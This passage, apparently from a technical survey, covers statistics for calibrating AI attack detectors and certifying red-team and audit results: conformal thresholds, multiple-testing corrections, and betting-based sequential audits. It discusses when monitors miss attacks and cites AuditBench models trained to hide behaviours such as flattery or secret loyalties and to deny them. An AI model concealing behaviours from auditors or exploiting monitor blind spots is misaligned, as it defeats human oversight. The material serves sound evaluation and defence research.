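|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57 | 0 | lowest score |
| 30 | 58 | 1 | second-lowest |
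| 60 | 59 | 2 | third-lowest |

With 20 folds instead of 60, the developer runs a third as many detectors but gets a lower threshold and more false alarms.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on two synthetic prediction problems. In the first, a linear model predicted 30 numbers from 50 inputs, and on average at most 10% of the numbers were allowed to fall outside their predicted ranges. In the second, a neural network predicted the times of the next six events in a sequence from the previous 60, and the limit was one event in six. Cross-validation and ordinary risk control with a separate calibration set both kept the average loss within the limit. Cross-validation gave narrower ranges when data were scarce, and in the first problem 20 folds gave fairly narrow ranges without too much training computation. A narrow range corresponds to a low false alarm rate in a detector, so these results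 give some reason to expect fewer false alarms, but the experiments involved no attacks or detectors.

### Retraining for every input

Full conformal prediction trains on all the attacks and avoids both the factor of two and the minmax rule's conservatism. For each new input, the developer temporarily adds it to the 60 attacks, trains a detector on all 61 and scores them all. The system flags the input unless it scores below at least 58 of the 60 attacks. Training treats all 61 alike, so if the new input is an attack, the chance of missing it is at most 3/61.

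The drawback is that the developer must retrain the detector for every message. A detector that memorises its training data would also give all 61 examples the top score and raise an alarm every time. The developer can prevent this by scoring each example with a detector trained on the other 60, but that takes 61 training runs per message.

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) found a kind of detector that needs no retraining. It measures how far a new case is from the nearest known unsafe case. In their work, the cases are robot states, and a person flags the unsafe ones. For prompts, a developer could measure the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

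To calibrate the detector, the developer measures the distance from each attack to its nearest neighbour among the other 59 and sorts the 60 distances. At a tolerance of 5%, the cutoff is the 58th smallest distance, since ⌈0.95 × 61⌉ = 58. The system raises an alarm when a new input lies within the cutoff distance of any known attack.

Full conformal prediction would add the new input to the attacks before measuring each attack's distance to its nearest neighbour. Leaving the input out can only increase these distances or leave them unchanged, so the region that triggers an alarm is at least as large. The developer can therefore calculate the cutoff once, from all 60 attacks, and still limit the average miss rate to 5%. If distances are symmetric and never tie, the average miss rate is between 2/61 and 3/61, so this shortcut makes the alarm only slightly more cautious.

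This cutoff works in the opposite direction from the one for suspicion scores. A short distance means danger, so the system raises an alarm at or below the cutoff. Multiplying every distance by −1 turns it into a suspicion score, so the 58th-smallest distance becomes the third-lowest score, and the alarm goes off at or above it. A developer who applies the cutoff in the wrong direction will have a monitor that ignores close copies of known attacks.

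Distance from unsafe cases may not be enough to separate attacks from ordinary traffic, so Feldman and colleagues subtract the distance to the nearest safe case. The guarantee still holds. In simulated drone flights with 25 unsafe examples, this raised fewer false alarms than using only the unsafe cases.

The nearest-neighbour method was also compared with standard classifiers that used 15 of the 25 unsafe examples for training and the other 10 for calibration. It did better than neural networks, support vector machines and an unweighted random forest. A random forest that gave the safe and unsafe classes equal weight did about as well, so reusing the data did not beat the best detector trained on a split. The split did limit the available guarantees, because 10 calibration examples cannot support a tolerance below 9.1%, while 25 can support 3.8%.

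### The flight-test monitor

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a warning system for test pilots. Pilots test aircraft whose exact dynamics are uncertain, and they need time to abandon a dangerous manoeuvre. In the study, the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A flight becomes unsafe when the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the warning must come at least a quarter of a second earlier.

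The researchers simulated flights with randomly chosen aircraft parameters until they had 50 unsafe ones. A linear model used the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, and the nearest-neighbour method scored that prediction. The researchers trained the linear model only on safe flights, so the nearest-neighbour method could use all 50 unsafe ones for both detection and calibration. At a tolerance of 5%, the cutoff is the 49th-smallest of the 50 calibration scores, and the monitor warns the pilot when a new score is at or below it.

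The study repeated the procedure with ten separate data sets and tested each monitor on 500 simulated flights. The average share of unsafe flights without a timely warning stayed within the tolerance. The monitor also raised fewer false alarms than every alternative, including a version without the prediction step, except a score based directly on the predicted sideways acceleration. That score requires knowing the safety limit beforehand, which developers of AI monitors seldom do. The study did not test whether the guarantee carries over to a real aircraft.

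The printed formula for the calibration scores mistakenly leaves out the distance from each unsafe case to its nearest unsafe neighbour and keeps only the distance to the nearest safe case. The earlier robot paper gives both terms, so its version is the one to use in code.

### Conditions on the training procedure

The 60 attacks and the next one must be exchangeable. The K-fold tournament proof requires slightly more, because it uses a whole extra fold of hypothetical future attacks. With ten folds of six, the 60 attacks must belong to an exchangeable sequence of at least 66. Independent draws from one population meet this condition.

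Training must also not depend on the order of the attacks. Full gradient descent meets this condition because it uses all the data at every step. Many neural networks are instead trained on small batches in sequence, so the result depends on the order. Randomly shuffling the attacks before each run solves this problem, because every order is then equally likely. Giving recent attacks more weight breaks the condition, as does training on attacks in the order testers found them.

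A more common mistake is to let a held-out attack influence the detector indirectly. Suppose the developer uses all 60 attacks to choose the detector's features, and only then divides the attacks into folds. Each detector now depends on the attacks held out from it. The developer has to repeat every step that uses the attacks within each fold, including the choice of features and settings. (Choosing the best of several finished detectors needs its own correction.) An engineer who rewrote the monitor's prompt after reading all 60 transcripts cannot repeat that step fold by fold, so the prompt must be calibrated on fresh attacks.

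The nearest-neighbour method has a similar restriction. Feldman and colleagues allow any representation of the data learned without the unsafe cases. In a test with camera images from simulated flights, they fitted some representations to the safe flights and took another from CLIP, an existing image model. A developer can use an existing text-embedding model, but fine-tuning it on the 60 attacks would invalidate the guarantee.

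If several attacks come from one family, leaving out a single attack is not enough, because others from that family remain in the training set. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) extends the jackknife+ to leave out whole groups.

### Which methods protect the set in hand

With split conformal prediction, the average guarantee holds for whichever detector training produced. With cross-validation, the guarantee also averages over the training data, so good training sets can offset very bad ones.

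K-fold methods have a guarantee for the set in hand, but it needs large folds. For Vovk's method and CV+, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate M satisfies

M ≤ 2ε + √(2 ln(K/δ) / (n/K)).

With 60 attacks in five folds and both ε and δ at 5%, the right-hand side is 98%, which is useless. Reducing it to 15% would take about 18,400 attacks.

Leave-one-out methods have no such guarantee unless the developer assumes more about the training algorithm. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an algorithm with which the jackknife+ fails on every future case for some training sets, and the share of such training sets approaches ε as n grows. A monitor with this problem would work for most training sets but miss every attack for the rest. *PRESCCO* (2026), a study of prediction intervals for patients, credits this result to Bian and Barber, who examined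 the question in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022). Full conformal prediction can fail in the same way.

Liang and Barber show in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) that stable training restores the guarantee. Stability also makes the choice between the jackknife and the jackknife+ matter less, because the two become equivalent in large samples, according to *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability* (2023). But someone has to prove that a particular training procedure is stable. Angelopoulos and colleagues list nearest-neighbour regression, ridge regression and some methods that average many models as examples of stable procedures, but a developer who fine-tunes a neural network has no comparable result.

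The nearest-neighbour detector has a proved guarantee only on average. Feldman and colleagues built 1,000 such detectors in simulation, each from 30 fresh unsafe cases. The average miss rate was within the proved limits, but individual detectors had higher or lower rates.

With only 60 attacks, the developer therefore has to decide which claim matters more. Cross-validation can support an average miss rate of 5% while training each detector on 59 of the attacks. To show with 95% confidence that the deployed detector's own miss rate is at most 5%, the developer needs 59 attacks not used in training, which leaves one to train on. A developer who needs the stronger claim has to train on attacks from another source or collect a second set.

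## Choosing among systems or thresholds on the same attacks

Developers usually compare several versions of a system, or many thresholds for a detector, and keep the one that does best. An upper bound on its failure rate is too low if it is computed as if there had been no other candidates, because a candidate that gets lucky on the test is more likely to be chosen.

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a system, each with a failure rate of exactly 5%, and tests each on its own 60 attacks. Any one version has a 4.6% chance of passing all 60, but the chance that at least one of the ten will is 38%. A developer who picks that version and claims its failure rate is below 4.9% is wrong. The best version usually looks safer than it is, even if it fails some attacks. Each version fails three times on average, but in 88% of all such ten-version comparisons, the best version fails at most once.

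A developer can mislead readers without intending to. If a team abandons nine versions after poor results and reports only the tenth, readers cannot tell that the bound is too low.

### When all candidates face the same attacks

Testing all ten versions on the same 60 attacks usually lowers the chance that at least one has a clean record, because related versions tend to fail on the same attacks. If all ten fail on exactly the same 5% of attacks, that chance is only 4.6%. If all ten fail on a shared 4% and each fails alone on another 1%, it is about 9%. But if no attack defeats more than one version, it is 39%, slightly higher than with separate sets. The developer rarely knows how much the failures overlap, so a proved bound has to allow for the worst case.

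Choosing among detectors has the same effect. Suppose a developer calibrates ten detectors on the same 60 attacks, setting each threshold at the third-lowest score, and then picks the detector with the fewest false alarms. This favours detectors whose thresholds came out too high by chance. Each detector has an average miss rate of 4.9%. If the ten miss rates vary independently and the developer always picks the detector with the highest one, that detector's miss rate averages 9.8%.

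### Dividing the error probability

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. If each of ten bounds has at most a 0.5% chance of being false, the chance that any of them is false is at most 5%, no matter how the results depend on one another. The developer can then report the bound for whichever version did best.

| Candidates | 95% bound after 60 attacks with no failures | Attacks without a failure needed to claim "below 5%" |
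|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 59 |
| 2 | 6.0% | 72 |
| 10 | 8.5% | 104 |
| 100 | 11.9% | 149 |
| 1,000 | 15.2% | 194 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds about 45 to the number of attacks required. The developer has to count as a candidate every version that might have been chosen, including discarded ones.

Another option is to choose the best version on 30 of the attacks and test only that version on the other 30. With no failures in the second half, the bound is 9.5%, which is worse than the 8.5% from testing all ten versions on all 60 attacks. At 95% confidence, the two methods give equal bounds for 20 versions, and splitting gives a lower bound for more than 20. Splitting also takes fewer verdicts, 330 instead of 600 in this example.

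### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn the choice of a setting into a series of hypothesis tests:

1. Before seeing the calibration data, list the candidate settings.
2. For each setting, compute a p-value, which limits the chance of a result this good if the setting's true error rate were above the tolerance ε. For pass-or-fail results, this is the binomial probability F(k; ε) of seeing k failures or fewer.
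3. Certify settings by a rule that has at most a probability δ of certifying even one setting with an error rate above ε.

The developer can then pick any certified setting for any reason, such as its false alarm rate on the same data. This is safe because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the list contains no bad settings. If the list is empty, the developer cannot make any claim.

The guarantee applies to the particular set of calibration attacks the developer has, so those attacks must be independent. Unlike conformal risk control, the method works even if lowering a threshold sometimes increases the harm. It can also enforce two limits at once, for example on misses and false alarms. The developer computes a p-value for each limit and uses the larger one.

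The Bonferroni correction is one rule for the third step, but Angelopoulos and colleagues note that its actual chance of error is typically far below δ. Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the settings. The developer orders the settings without looking at the calibration data, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can certify a bad setting only if it first certifies the earliest bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ.

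For example, a developer might have 100 candidate thresholds for a detector and 60 calibration attacks. The developer tests the thresholds from lowest to highest. As long as the detector misses no attacks, the p-value at a 5% tolerance is 4.6%, so each threshold passes. At the first threshold that misses one attack, the p-value rises to 19% and the procedure stops. It has certified every candidate up to the lowest attack score, the same limit the beta distribution gave earlier. The Bonferroni correction would certify none of the 100, because it requires 149 attacks without a miss.

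A bad order can leave every system uncertified. If the developer tests ten systems in sequence and the first fails even once in 60 attacks, the procedure certifies none of them, even if the other nine never fail. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 60 attacks. The developer can use public benchmarks or earlier test results to choose the order, but must not use results from the 60 attacks.

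A more flexible rule gives each candidate a share of δ and transfers a certified candidate's share to the others. With 93 attacks, two systems and δ = 5%, each system starts with 2.5%. If the first has no failures, its p-value is 0.8%, so it is certified and the second system gets the full 5%. The second can then be certified with one failure, which gives a p-value just under 5% and would have been too high for its original 2.5% share.

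*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed-sequence testing to find important content missing from AI-written medical summaries. The system shows a clinician each source sentence that scores above one threshold for importance and another for being absent from the summary. Before calibration, 441 pairs of thresholds were listed from the most permissive to the strictest. At a tolerance of 15% and 95% confidence, the method needs at least 19 documents, while a Bonferroni correction for 441 pairs would need 56. Across five datasets, the system failed to show between 2% and 10% of omissions on average, but clinicians had to check up to 72% of the source sentences.

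Bedi and colleagues also warn against calibrating one threshold and adding an uncalibrated one later. An attack then has to get past only one of the two thresholds, as with a guard that acts only when two detectors agree, so the original bound no longer applies.

### Certifying a model against every setting of an attack

A developer choosing among systems needs only one certified system, but a system has to withstand every way of attacking that an attacker could choose. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this second problem for image classifiers. An automated attack on a classifier has settings, such as the number of steps it takes to alter an image and the size of each step. PROSAC certifies a limit on the attack's success rate at the settings most favorable to the attacker.

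It computes a p-value for each setting and certifies the model only if every p-value is at most δ. This does not require dividing δ among the settings. If the success rate exceeds the tolerance at even one setting, that setting's p-value is at most δ with probability at most δ, so the chance of certifying the model is also at most δ.

If a model withstands all 600 attempts from testing 60 inputs at each of ten settings, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at the worst setting is 4.9%, but passing such a test is difficult. A model with a 1% failure rate at every setting has only a 0.2% chance of passing if the failures are independent. The chance is higher if the same inputs cause failures at different settings, and it reaches 55% if the failures coincide completely.

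For attacks with many possible settings, PROSAC uses Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next setting to try. This search may not find the worst setting, so the theorem requires a cutoff stricter than δ. Feng and colleagues give the size of this adjustment only up to an unspecified constant, so a developer cannot compute the cutoff from the theorem. A developer can avoid this problem by testing every setting on a short list.

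The experiments used 1,000 images and nine models, with a tolerance of 10% and δ = 5%. Larger models were generally more robust than smaller ones from the same family. The certificate covers one type of attack at one strength (a fixed limit on how much the attacker may change the image), so a new type of attack requires a new certificate.

### How often uncorrected thresholds fail

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured the effect of skipping the correction. They studied detectors that either accept an input or decline to decide, with a limit on the error rate among accepted inputs. The uncorrected rule is to pick the most permissive threshold whose observed error rate is within the limit.

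With simulated data, 200 calibration points and a limit of 5%, the true error rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials. On recordings of faulty machines and on AI-generated images, the rule's error rate exceeded its limit in up to 68% of random splits. Searching many thresholds explains only part of this, because even a single threshold whose observed error rate just meets the limit has a roughly even chance of a true error rate above it.

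The corrected rules divided an error probability of 10% among all 200 thresholds. They exceeded the limit in none of 2,700 simulated runs and in two of 3,000 runs on real data, partly because in many runs they accepted no inputs and so could make no errors. In simulations where 30% of inputs were errors, the rule based on the exact binomial bound accepted nothing at a limit of 5%. At a limit of 20%, it accepted 48% of inputs, while the uncorrected rule accepted 83% but exceeded the limit in 59% of trials. A rule based on Hoeffding's inequality accepted nothing in eight of nine simulated settings.

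With 60 calibration points, the same correction is too strict to be useful. To certify an error rate of at most 10%, the exact binomial rule would need 61 accepted points without an error, one more than the developer has. Fixed-sequence testing needs only 22, provided the first threshold accepts at least that many. Much of the looseness that Zhou and Wang found therefore comes from dividing δ by 200, which a developer can avoid by ordering the thresholds in advance, if that is possible.

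### Calibrating one stage after another

Some monitors have several stages, and the developer calibrates each stage only on the cases that passed the previous one. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, ask when the same calibration cases can be reused at every stage. They apply their theorems to setting stock levels along a supply chain, but the theorems are general.

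One experiment used 40 calibration points drawn at random between 0 and 1. The first stage was meant to keep the lower half, and the second to keep the upper half of what remained, so a new point should pass both with a probability of at least 25%. When both stages used the same 40 points, the exact probability was 10/41, or 24.4%, and a simulation with 100,000 repetitions matched this. Using separate points for each stage raised the probability to 27.3%.

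The shortfall arises because the point that sets the first threshold always passes the first stage, but a new point might not. Leaving that point out of the second stage raises the probability to 11/41, or 26.8%. Yang and colleagues prove that this correction makes reuse harmless for any number of stages, provided the developer fixed all the scores before calibration and no scores tie.

Reuse is riskier if the developer retrains a later detector on attacks from an earlier stage. Suppose the developer trains the new detector on 20 old attacks, then calibrates it on those 20 plus 40 fresh ones. If all 60 were fresh, setting the threshold at the third-lowest score would keep the average miss rate below 5%. But the detector may score the 20 old attacks so high that the three lowest scores all belong to fresh attacks, and the average miss rate can then reach 3/41, or 7.3%. The second-lowest score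 is a valid threshold, but the developer could do at least as well with the 40 fresh attacks alone.

This is a worst case that may not occur in practice. In a three-stage simulation with 1,200 calibration cases, reusing cases with retraining gave a success rate of 82.0%, against a target of 81.8%. Using fresh cases at every stage gives a guarantee but uses up data quickly. With 300 cases and ten stages, at least one stage had too few cases for a usable threshold in 33 of 50 runs with retraining. A compromise is to reuse cases while the scores stay fixed and collect fresh ones only after retraining.

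### The reusable holdout

So far the developer has listed the candidates or stages in advance, but in practice one result often suggests what to try next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) presents a way to answer many questions chosen this way from one holdout set, meaning data kept back for checking results.

Their algorithm, Thresholdout, gives the developer only indirect access to the holdout set. When the developer requests an average, such as a failure rate, the algorithm compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. Otherwise it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops returning values. The noise hides the influence of any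 single holdout example, so the developer cannot gradually tailor a system to those examples.

For small budgets, the theorem requires

n ≥ 1,536 B ln(4m/δ) / τ²,

where B is the budget, m the number of questions and τ the largest error allowed in an answer. With one question, a budget of one and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is about 6,700/τ². An error of at most five percentage points therefore requires 2.7 million holdout examples. With 60 attacks, the guaranteed margin is more than 1,000 percentage points, which says nothing about a rate between 0% and 100%. Dwork and colleagues say that their analysis could be tighter, but the guarantee would need to improve more than a hundredfold before it said anything at all at n = 60. The method suits large data sets and long series of questions, because the required number of examples grows only with the logarithm of m.

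### Repairing a system and testing it again

Engineers most often reuse attacks by repairing a system after it fails and running the same attacks again. The strength of the second result as evidence depends on what they learned from the first.

Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, an algorithm that returns only yes or no and stops after a fixed number of yeses. They prove its guarantee by counting the possible sequences of answers, and the same idea works for a small attack set. Suppose a separate tester keeps the 60 attacks secret and tells the engineers only whether the system withstood all of them. The engineers revise the system after each "no" and stop at the first "yes". Every version before the last gets a "no", so the engineers could have planned the whole series in advance. Ten attempts therefore need the same statistical correction as ten candidates fixed in advance.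 If any of the ten versions withstands all 60 attacks, the bound is 8.5%, and a claim of "below 5%" requires 104 secret attacks.

More detailed feedback raises the bound further. If the tester also reveals how many attacks succeeded, there are 60 possible bad results, and each could lead to a different second version. Including the original, there are 61 candidates, and the bound after a clean second test is 11.2%. With a third version, there are 3,661 candidates, and the bound after a clean third test is 17.0%.

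Engineers usually read the successful attacks before repairing a system. The same counting still gives a bound if they decide beforehand to attempt a repair only after three or fewer failures, and to base it only on the attacks that succeeded. If three of the 60 attacks succeed and the repaired system withstands the other 57, its failure rate is below 21% with 95% confidence. The three attacks used for the repair don't count as evidence for this bound, and the bound no longer holds if the engineers also studied the other 57.

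The unrepaired system, with three failures in 60, had a better bound of 12.4%. The repaired system's bound is higher because a repair can create new weaknesses. A filter that only blocks prompts, added in front of an unchanged model, cannot create new failures on single-prompt attacks. The 12.4% bound still applies after such a repair, although the repair has probably lowered the true failure rate.

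To show that the failure rate has fallen below 5%, the developer needs at least 59 fresh attacks and no failures. A developer who plans to try again with a fresh set after a failure has to divide δ = 5% among the rounds. Giving half of δ to the first round, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on keeps the total below 5% for any number of rounds. The first three rounds then require 72, 86 and 99 fresh attacks.

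## Collecting attacks adaptively and stopping early

A fixed-n bound requires the developer to choose the number of attacks in advance and draw them at random from the stated population. Red-teamers rarely work this way. They follow up on the techniques that work, drop the ones that don't, and stop when they are satisfied or run out of time.

### How adaptive testing breaks the bounds

Suppose a developer recalculates the exact 95% bound on the failure rate after every attack and stops as soon as the bound falls below 5%. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the system has a 4.8% chance of passing at 59 attacks but a 10.6% chance of passing by attack 153, because the developer can make up for one, two or three failures by running more attacks. If the developer keeps testing indefinitely, the system will eventually pass. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, call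 this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual intervals for benchmark scores have the same weakness, because their guarantee holds only if the number of questions is chosen beforehand.

The rule for making further attempts can also change which attack looks best. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reversed the ranking of two jailbreak methods by changing the number and arrangement of attempts.

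Choosing attacks for their difficulty can inflate the measured failure rate, even if the number of attacks is fixed. Suppose ten attack families are equally common, and a system fails half the time on one family and never on the others. Its overall failure rate is 5%. A tester who tries three attacks from each family, notices the failures and spends another 30 attacks on the weak family will see about 17 failures in 60, or 28%. If the tester recorded each attack's family, reweighting the results could recover the overall rate. But a red-teamer who invents prompts in response to earlier replies doesn't know how likely each prompt was to be chosen, so the results can't be reweighted this way.

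### Betting against a hypothesis

An e-process allows the tester to choose each attack in light of earlier results and to stop at any time. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain the idea through a betting game. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each result before seeing it, at odds that give no expected gain if the hypothesis is true. Formally, an e-process is a sequence of non-negative numbers E₁, E₂, … whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, if the hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever becoming rich:

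P(Eₜ ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ.

For δ = 5%, the tester rejects the hypothesis if the bettor's wealth reaches the limit of 20. If the hypothesis is true, a bettor who stops on reaching 20 has an expected final wealth of at most 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

To test the hypothesis that a system responds safely at least 90% of the time, a tester might bet that the true rate is 70%. Each result multiplies the tester's wealth by the result's probability at a 70% rate divided by its probability at a 90% rate. A failure multiplies it by 0.30/0.10 = 3, and a safe response by 0.70/0.90 = 7/9, or about 0.78. The expected multiplier is 0.9 × 7/9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1 if the system is safe exactly 90% of the time, and below 1 if it is safer.

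Three failures in a row raise the wealth to 27, so the tester can reject the hypothesis after three attacks. Four failures in nine attacks are also enough, as are six in 20. If the system is safe 70% of the time, the wealth takes about 22 attacks on average to reach the limit. A system that is safe 85% of the time also violates the hypothesis, but the wealth tends to shrink because the tester bet on a much less safe system.

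A running product of bets is guaranteed to be an e-process only if the bets are fair given everything that has already happened (*E-values as statistical evidence*, 2026). *Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026) shows how violating this condition can cause false alarms. In a trial of insulin dosing, the bets were against the hypothesis that a simulator reproduces real participants' responses. The monitor raised false alarms in 95% of trials when the simulator ignored participants' histories, compared with 2% when the simulator took account of them.

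Another team can continue the test. If the first team stops after two failures with a wealth of 9, the second can start from 9, design its own attacks and reject the hypothesis after one more failure. Ramdas and Wang prove that the combined record is still an e-process. The second team must carry over losses as well as gains, and the system being tested must stay the same.

### The two hypotheses of an audit

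If the tester chooses the attacks, the bet is fair only if the system is at least 90% safe on whichever kind of attack comes next, so a hypothesis about the system's average is not enough. Zhou and colleagues' audit tests a stronger hypothesis, that the system performs well on every sizeable group of inputs. They define a failure mode as a group that makes up at least a set share of inputs, such as 5%, and on which the system's success rate is below a threshold, such as 85%.

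The null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. The auditor picks a group, draws an input from it at random, scores the response and updates the bet. If the auditor's wealth reaches 20, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that a failure mode exists.

Failing to find a failure mode does not show that there is none, so Zhou and colleagues add an auditor's hypothesis that, within a budget of m observations, the search will reach a point after which every group it chooses is below the threshold. A second bettor bets against this hypothesis and gains when the system succeeds. If that bettor's wealth reaches 20, the system passes the audit.

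The second bettor has to wait until observation m because, before then, an auditor who is about to find a failure mode can have the same record as one who never will. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at telling them apart early. They also show that each test can use the full δ, because the two hypotheses cannot both be true.

A search is consistent if it eventually settles on groups below the threshold whenever a failure mode exists. A theorem shows that, with a consistent search, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as m grows without limit, because the search settles on failing groups exactly when a failure mode exists. Passing the audit in that limit would certify that the system has no failure mode.

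Searches that combine random sampling with a model that learns where the system fails can be consistent, as can searches that concentrate on the most informative inputs. But consistency is a guarantee only as the number of observations grows without bound, and it does not determine how many a search needs. With a budget of 40 observations, a consistent search may not have come near the failure mode. Taken literally, passing shows only that at least one group chosen after the budget was spent met the threshold.

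### Experiments on failing groups

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a system's accuracy on 448 difficult science questions. They set the threshold at 85%, the smallest group size at 5% and the budget at 40, and allowed up to 250 observations. In the defective versions, accuracy on chemistry questions ranged from 25–40% in the worst case to 60–77% in the mildest. They ran each setting 100 times with several auditors.

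The adaptive auditor used a small ensemble of neural networks, retrained after every answer, to predict which questions the system would get wrong. It detected failure modes far more often than auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance. The best betting method adjusted the predicted success rate as results arrived and spread the initial wealth over many possible starting times, because an auditor needs time to learn where the failures are. In the 90% example, 40 attacks on groups where the system is 95% safe would typically reduce the wealth to less than 0.001. A fiftieth of the initial wealth, reserved for a bet that starts at attack 41, would still be worth 0.02.

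The paper's abstract mentions conclusions from as few as 20 observations. In the main experiment, the rejections after 15 to 25 observations were findings of failure, and they came from an "oracle" auditor that already knew the failure mode. With a budget of 40 and a threshold of 85%, no system can pass before observation 58, because even a bettor who stakes everything on perfect performance needs 19 successes in a row to reach a wealth of 20.

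The second experiment tested a language-model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, which was above the 83% threshold. But agreement in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%, and 11 categories fell below the threshold. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the betting method that had worked best on the science questions again had the highest power. A third experiment, with a bird-image classifier and simulated accuracy, gave similar results.

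These experiments support the use of adaptive auditors, but the failures were easier to find than many safety failures would be. Chemistry made up 42% of the science questions, and the 11 weak categories made up 39% of the clinical comparisons. None of the experiments involved an adversary trying to get around safety rules.

Red-teamers who write their own attacks also face a problem that did not arise with the science questions. Suppose one odd prompt breaks the system, and the tester rewords it three times and gets three more failures. A bet on those rewordings reaches 27, but together they may represent one input in a million. The failures are real, but they do not show that a sizeable group of inputs is unsafe, because the tester did not draw the prompts at random from such a group. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that when an auditor generates the test cases, the failing group may be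 smaller than the stated minimum, and a pass applies only to the inputs as the generator represents them.

### What a passed audit shows

Auditors with a plan fixed in advance often passed systems that had a failure mode. The statistical test still worked correctly, because their searches were unlikely to find the problem. When the system had no failure mode, the better auditors needed substantially more observations before it passed. A quick pass may therefore mean only that the auditor was weak.

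Bortolato's method has a similar limit. In an audit of a language model offered through an interface, choosing prompts adaptively cut the number of queries by up to 61%, but the test cannot detect a discrepancy on prompts the auditor never chooses.

A developer who wants to present a passed audit as evidence of robustness should therefore measure how often the same auditor finds weaknesses known to exist, which extends the positive control described earlier to a whole search. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid confessing to it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best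 tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue.

If someone checks every guess, so that false reports do not count, an unsuccessful search multiplies the odds of a hidden behaviour by 0.65 with chat access and by 0.42 with the best tool, which in both cases is far from enough to certify safety.

Repeating the search helps less than the average success rate implies. The investigator with chat access found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. If every run on the deferential models had the same chance of success, three runs would all miss the behaviour 40% of the time, compared with 27% calculated from the overall average. Using a different method may help more than repeating the same one. When the investigator could read summaries of conversations from an automated auditing tool,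 it found deference in 41 of 64 runs, although it did worse on animal welfare.

The detection rate also depends on how the developer plants the weakness. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the milder training against confession. It helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had received the stronger training against confession. A developer who tests the auditor only on weaknesses that are easy to find will overestimate its detection rate. The planted weaknesses should vary in kind and difficulty, and the auditors should not know which systems contain them.

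The developer must also confirm that each planted weakness is present. If a model hardly shows the planted behaviour, the developer learns little about an auditor that fails to find it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required a model to show the planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to trigger prompts, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only seven of 13 AuditBench models met both conditions.

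The detection rate measured with a positive control has sampling error. If an auditor finds 17 of 20 independently planted weaknesses, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its detection rate is at least 66%.

*STADS* (2018) gives software testers another way to judge whether a search is complete. It uses the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds of behaviour seen exactly once by the number of tests. If three kinds have appeared once each in 60 tests, the estimated chance that the next test reveals a new kind is 5%. However, with 60 tests, the typical error is only proven to be at most about 13 percentage points. The method also assumes that tests are drawn at random from a fixed source, so it suits an automatic attack generator better than a person who learns from each reply.

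### What early stopping costs

Stopping early can save many observations on average. Ramdas and Wang compare two tests of whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, each with false positive and false negative rates of about 5%. The test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses. The sequential test, which can stop early, needs about 139 on average, though some runs take longer.

If both tests have the same maximum number of observations, however, the sequential test can detect a real effect less often than the fixed test. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example with at most 100 observations in which the fixed test detects a real effect 91% of the time. A standard sequential test detects it 79% of the time if the tester knows the size of the effect, and 47% if the tester has to learn it from the data.

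A developer can also use betting to certify an average failure rate, provided the attacks are drawn at random from the population. To test the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 5%, the developer bets that it is 1%. Each safe response multiplies the developer's wealth by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The table compares the number of attacks needed to claim "below 5%" at 95% confidence.

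| Failures | Attacks, number fixed in advance | Attacks, stopping allowed at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 193 |

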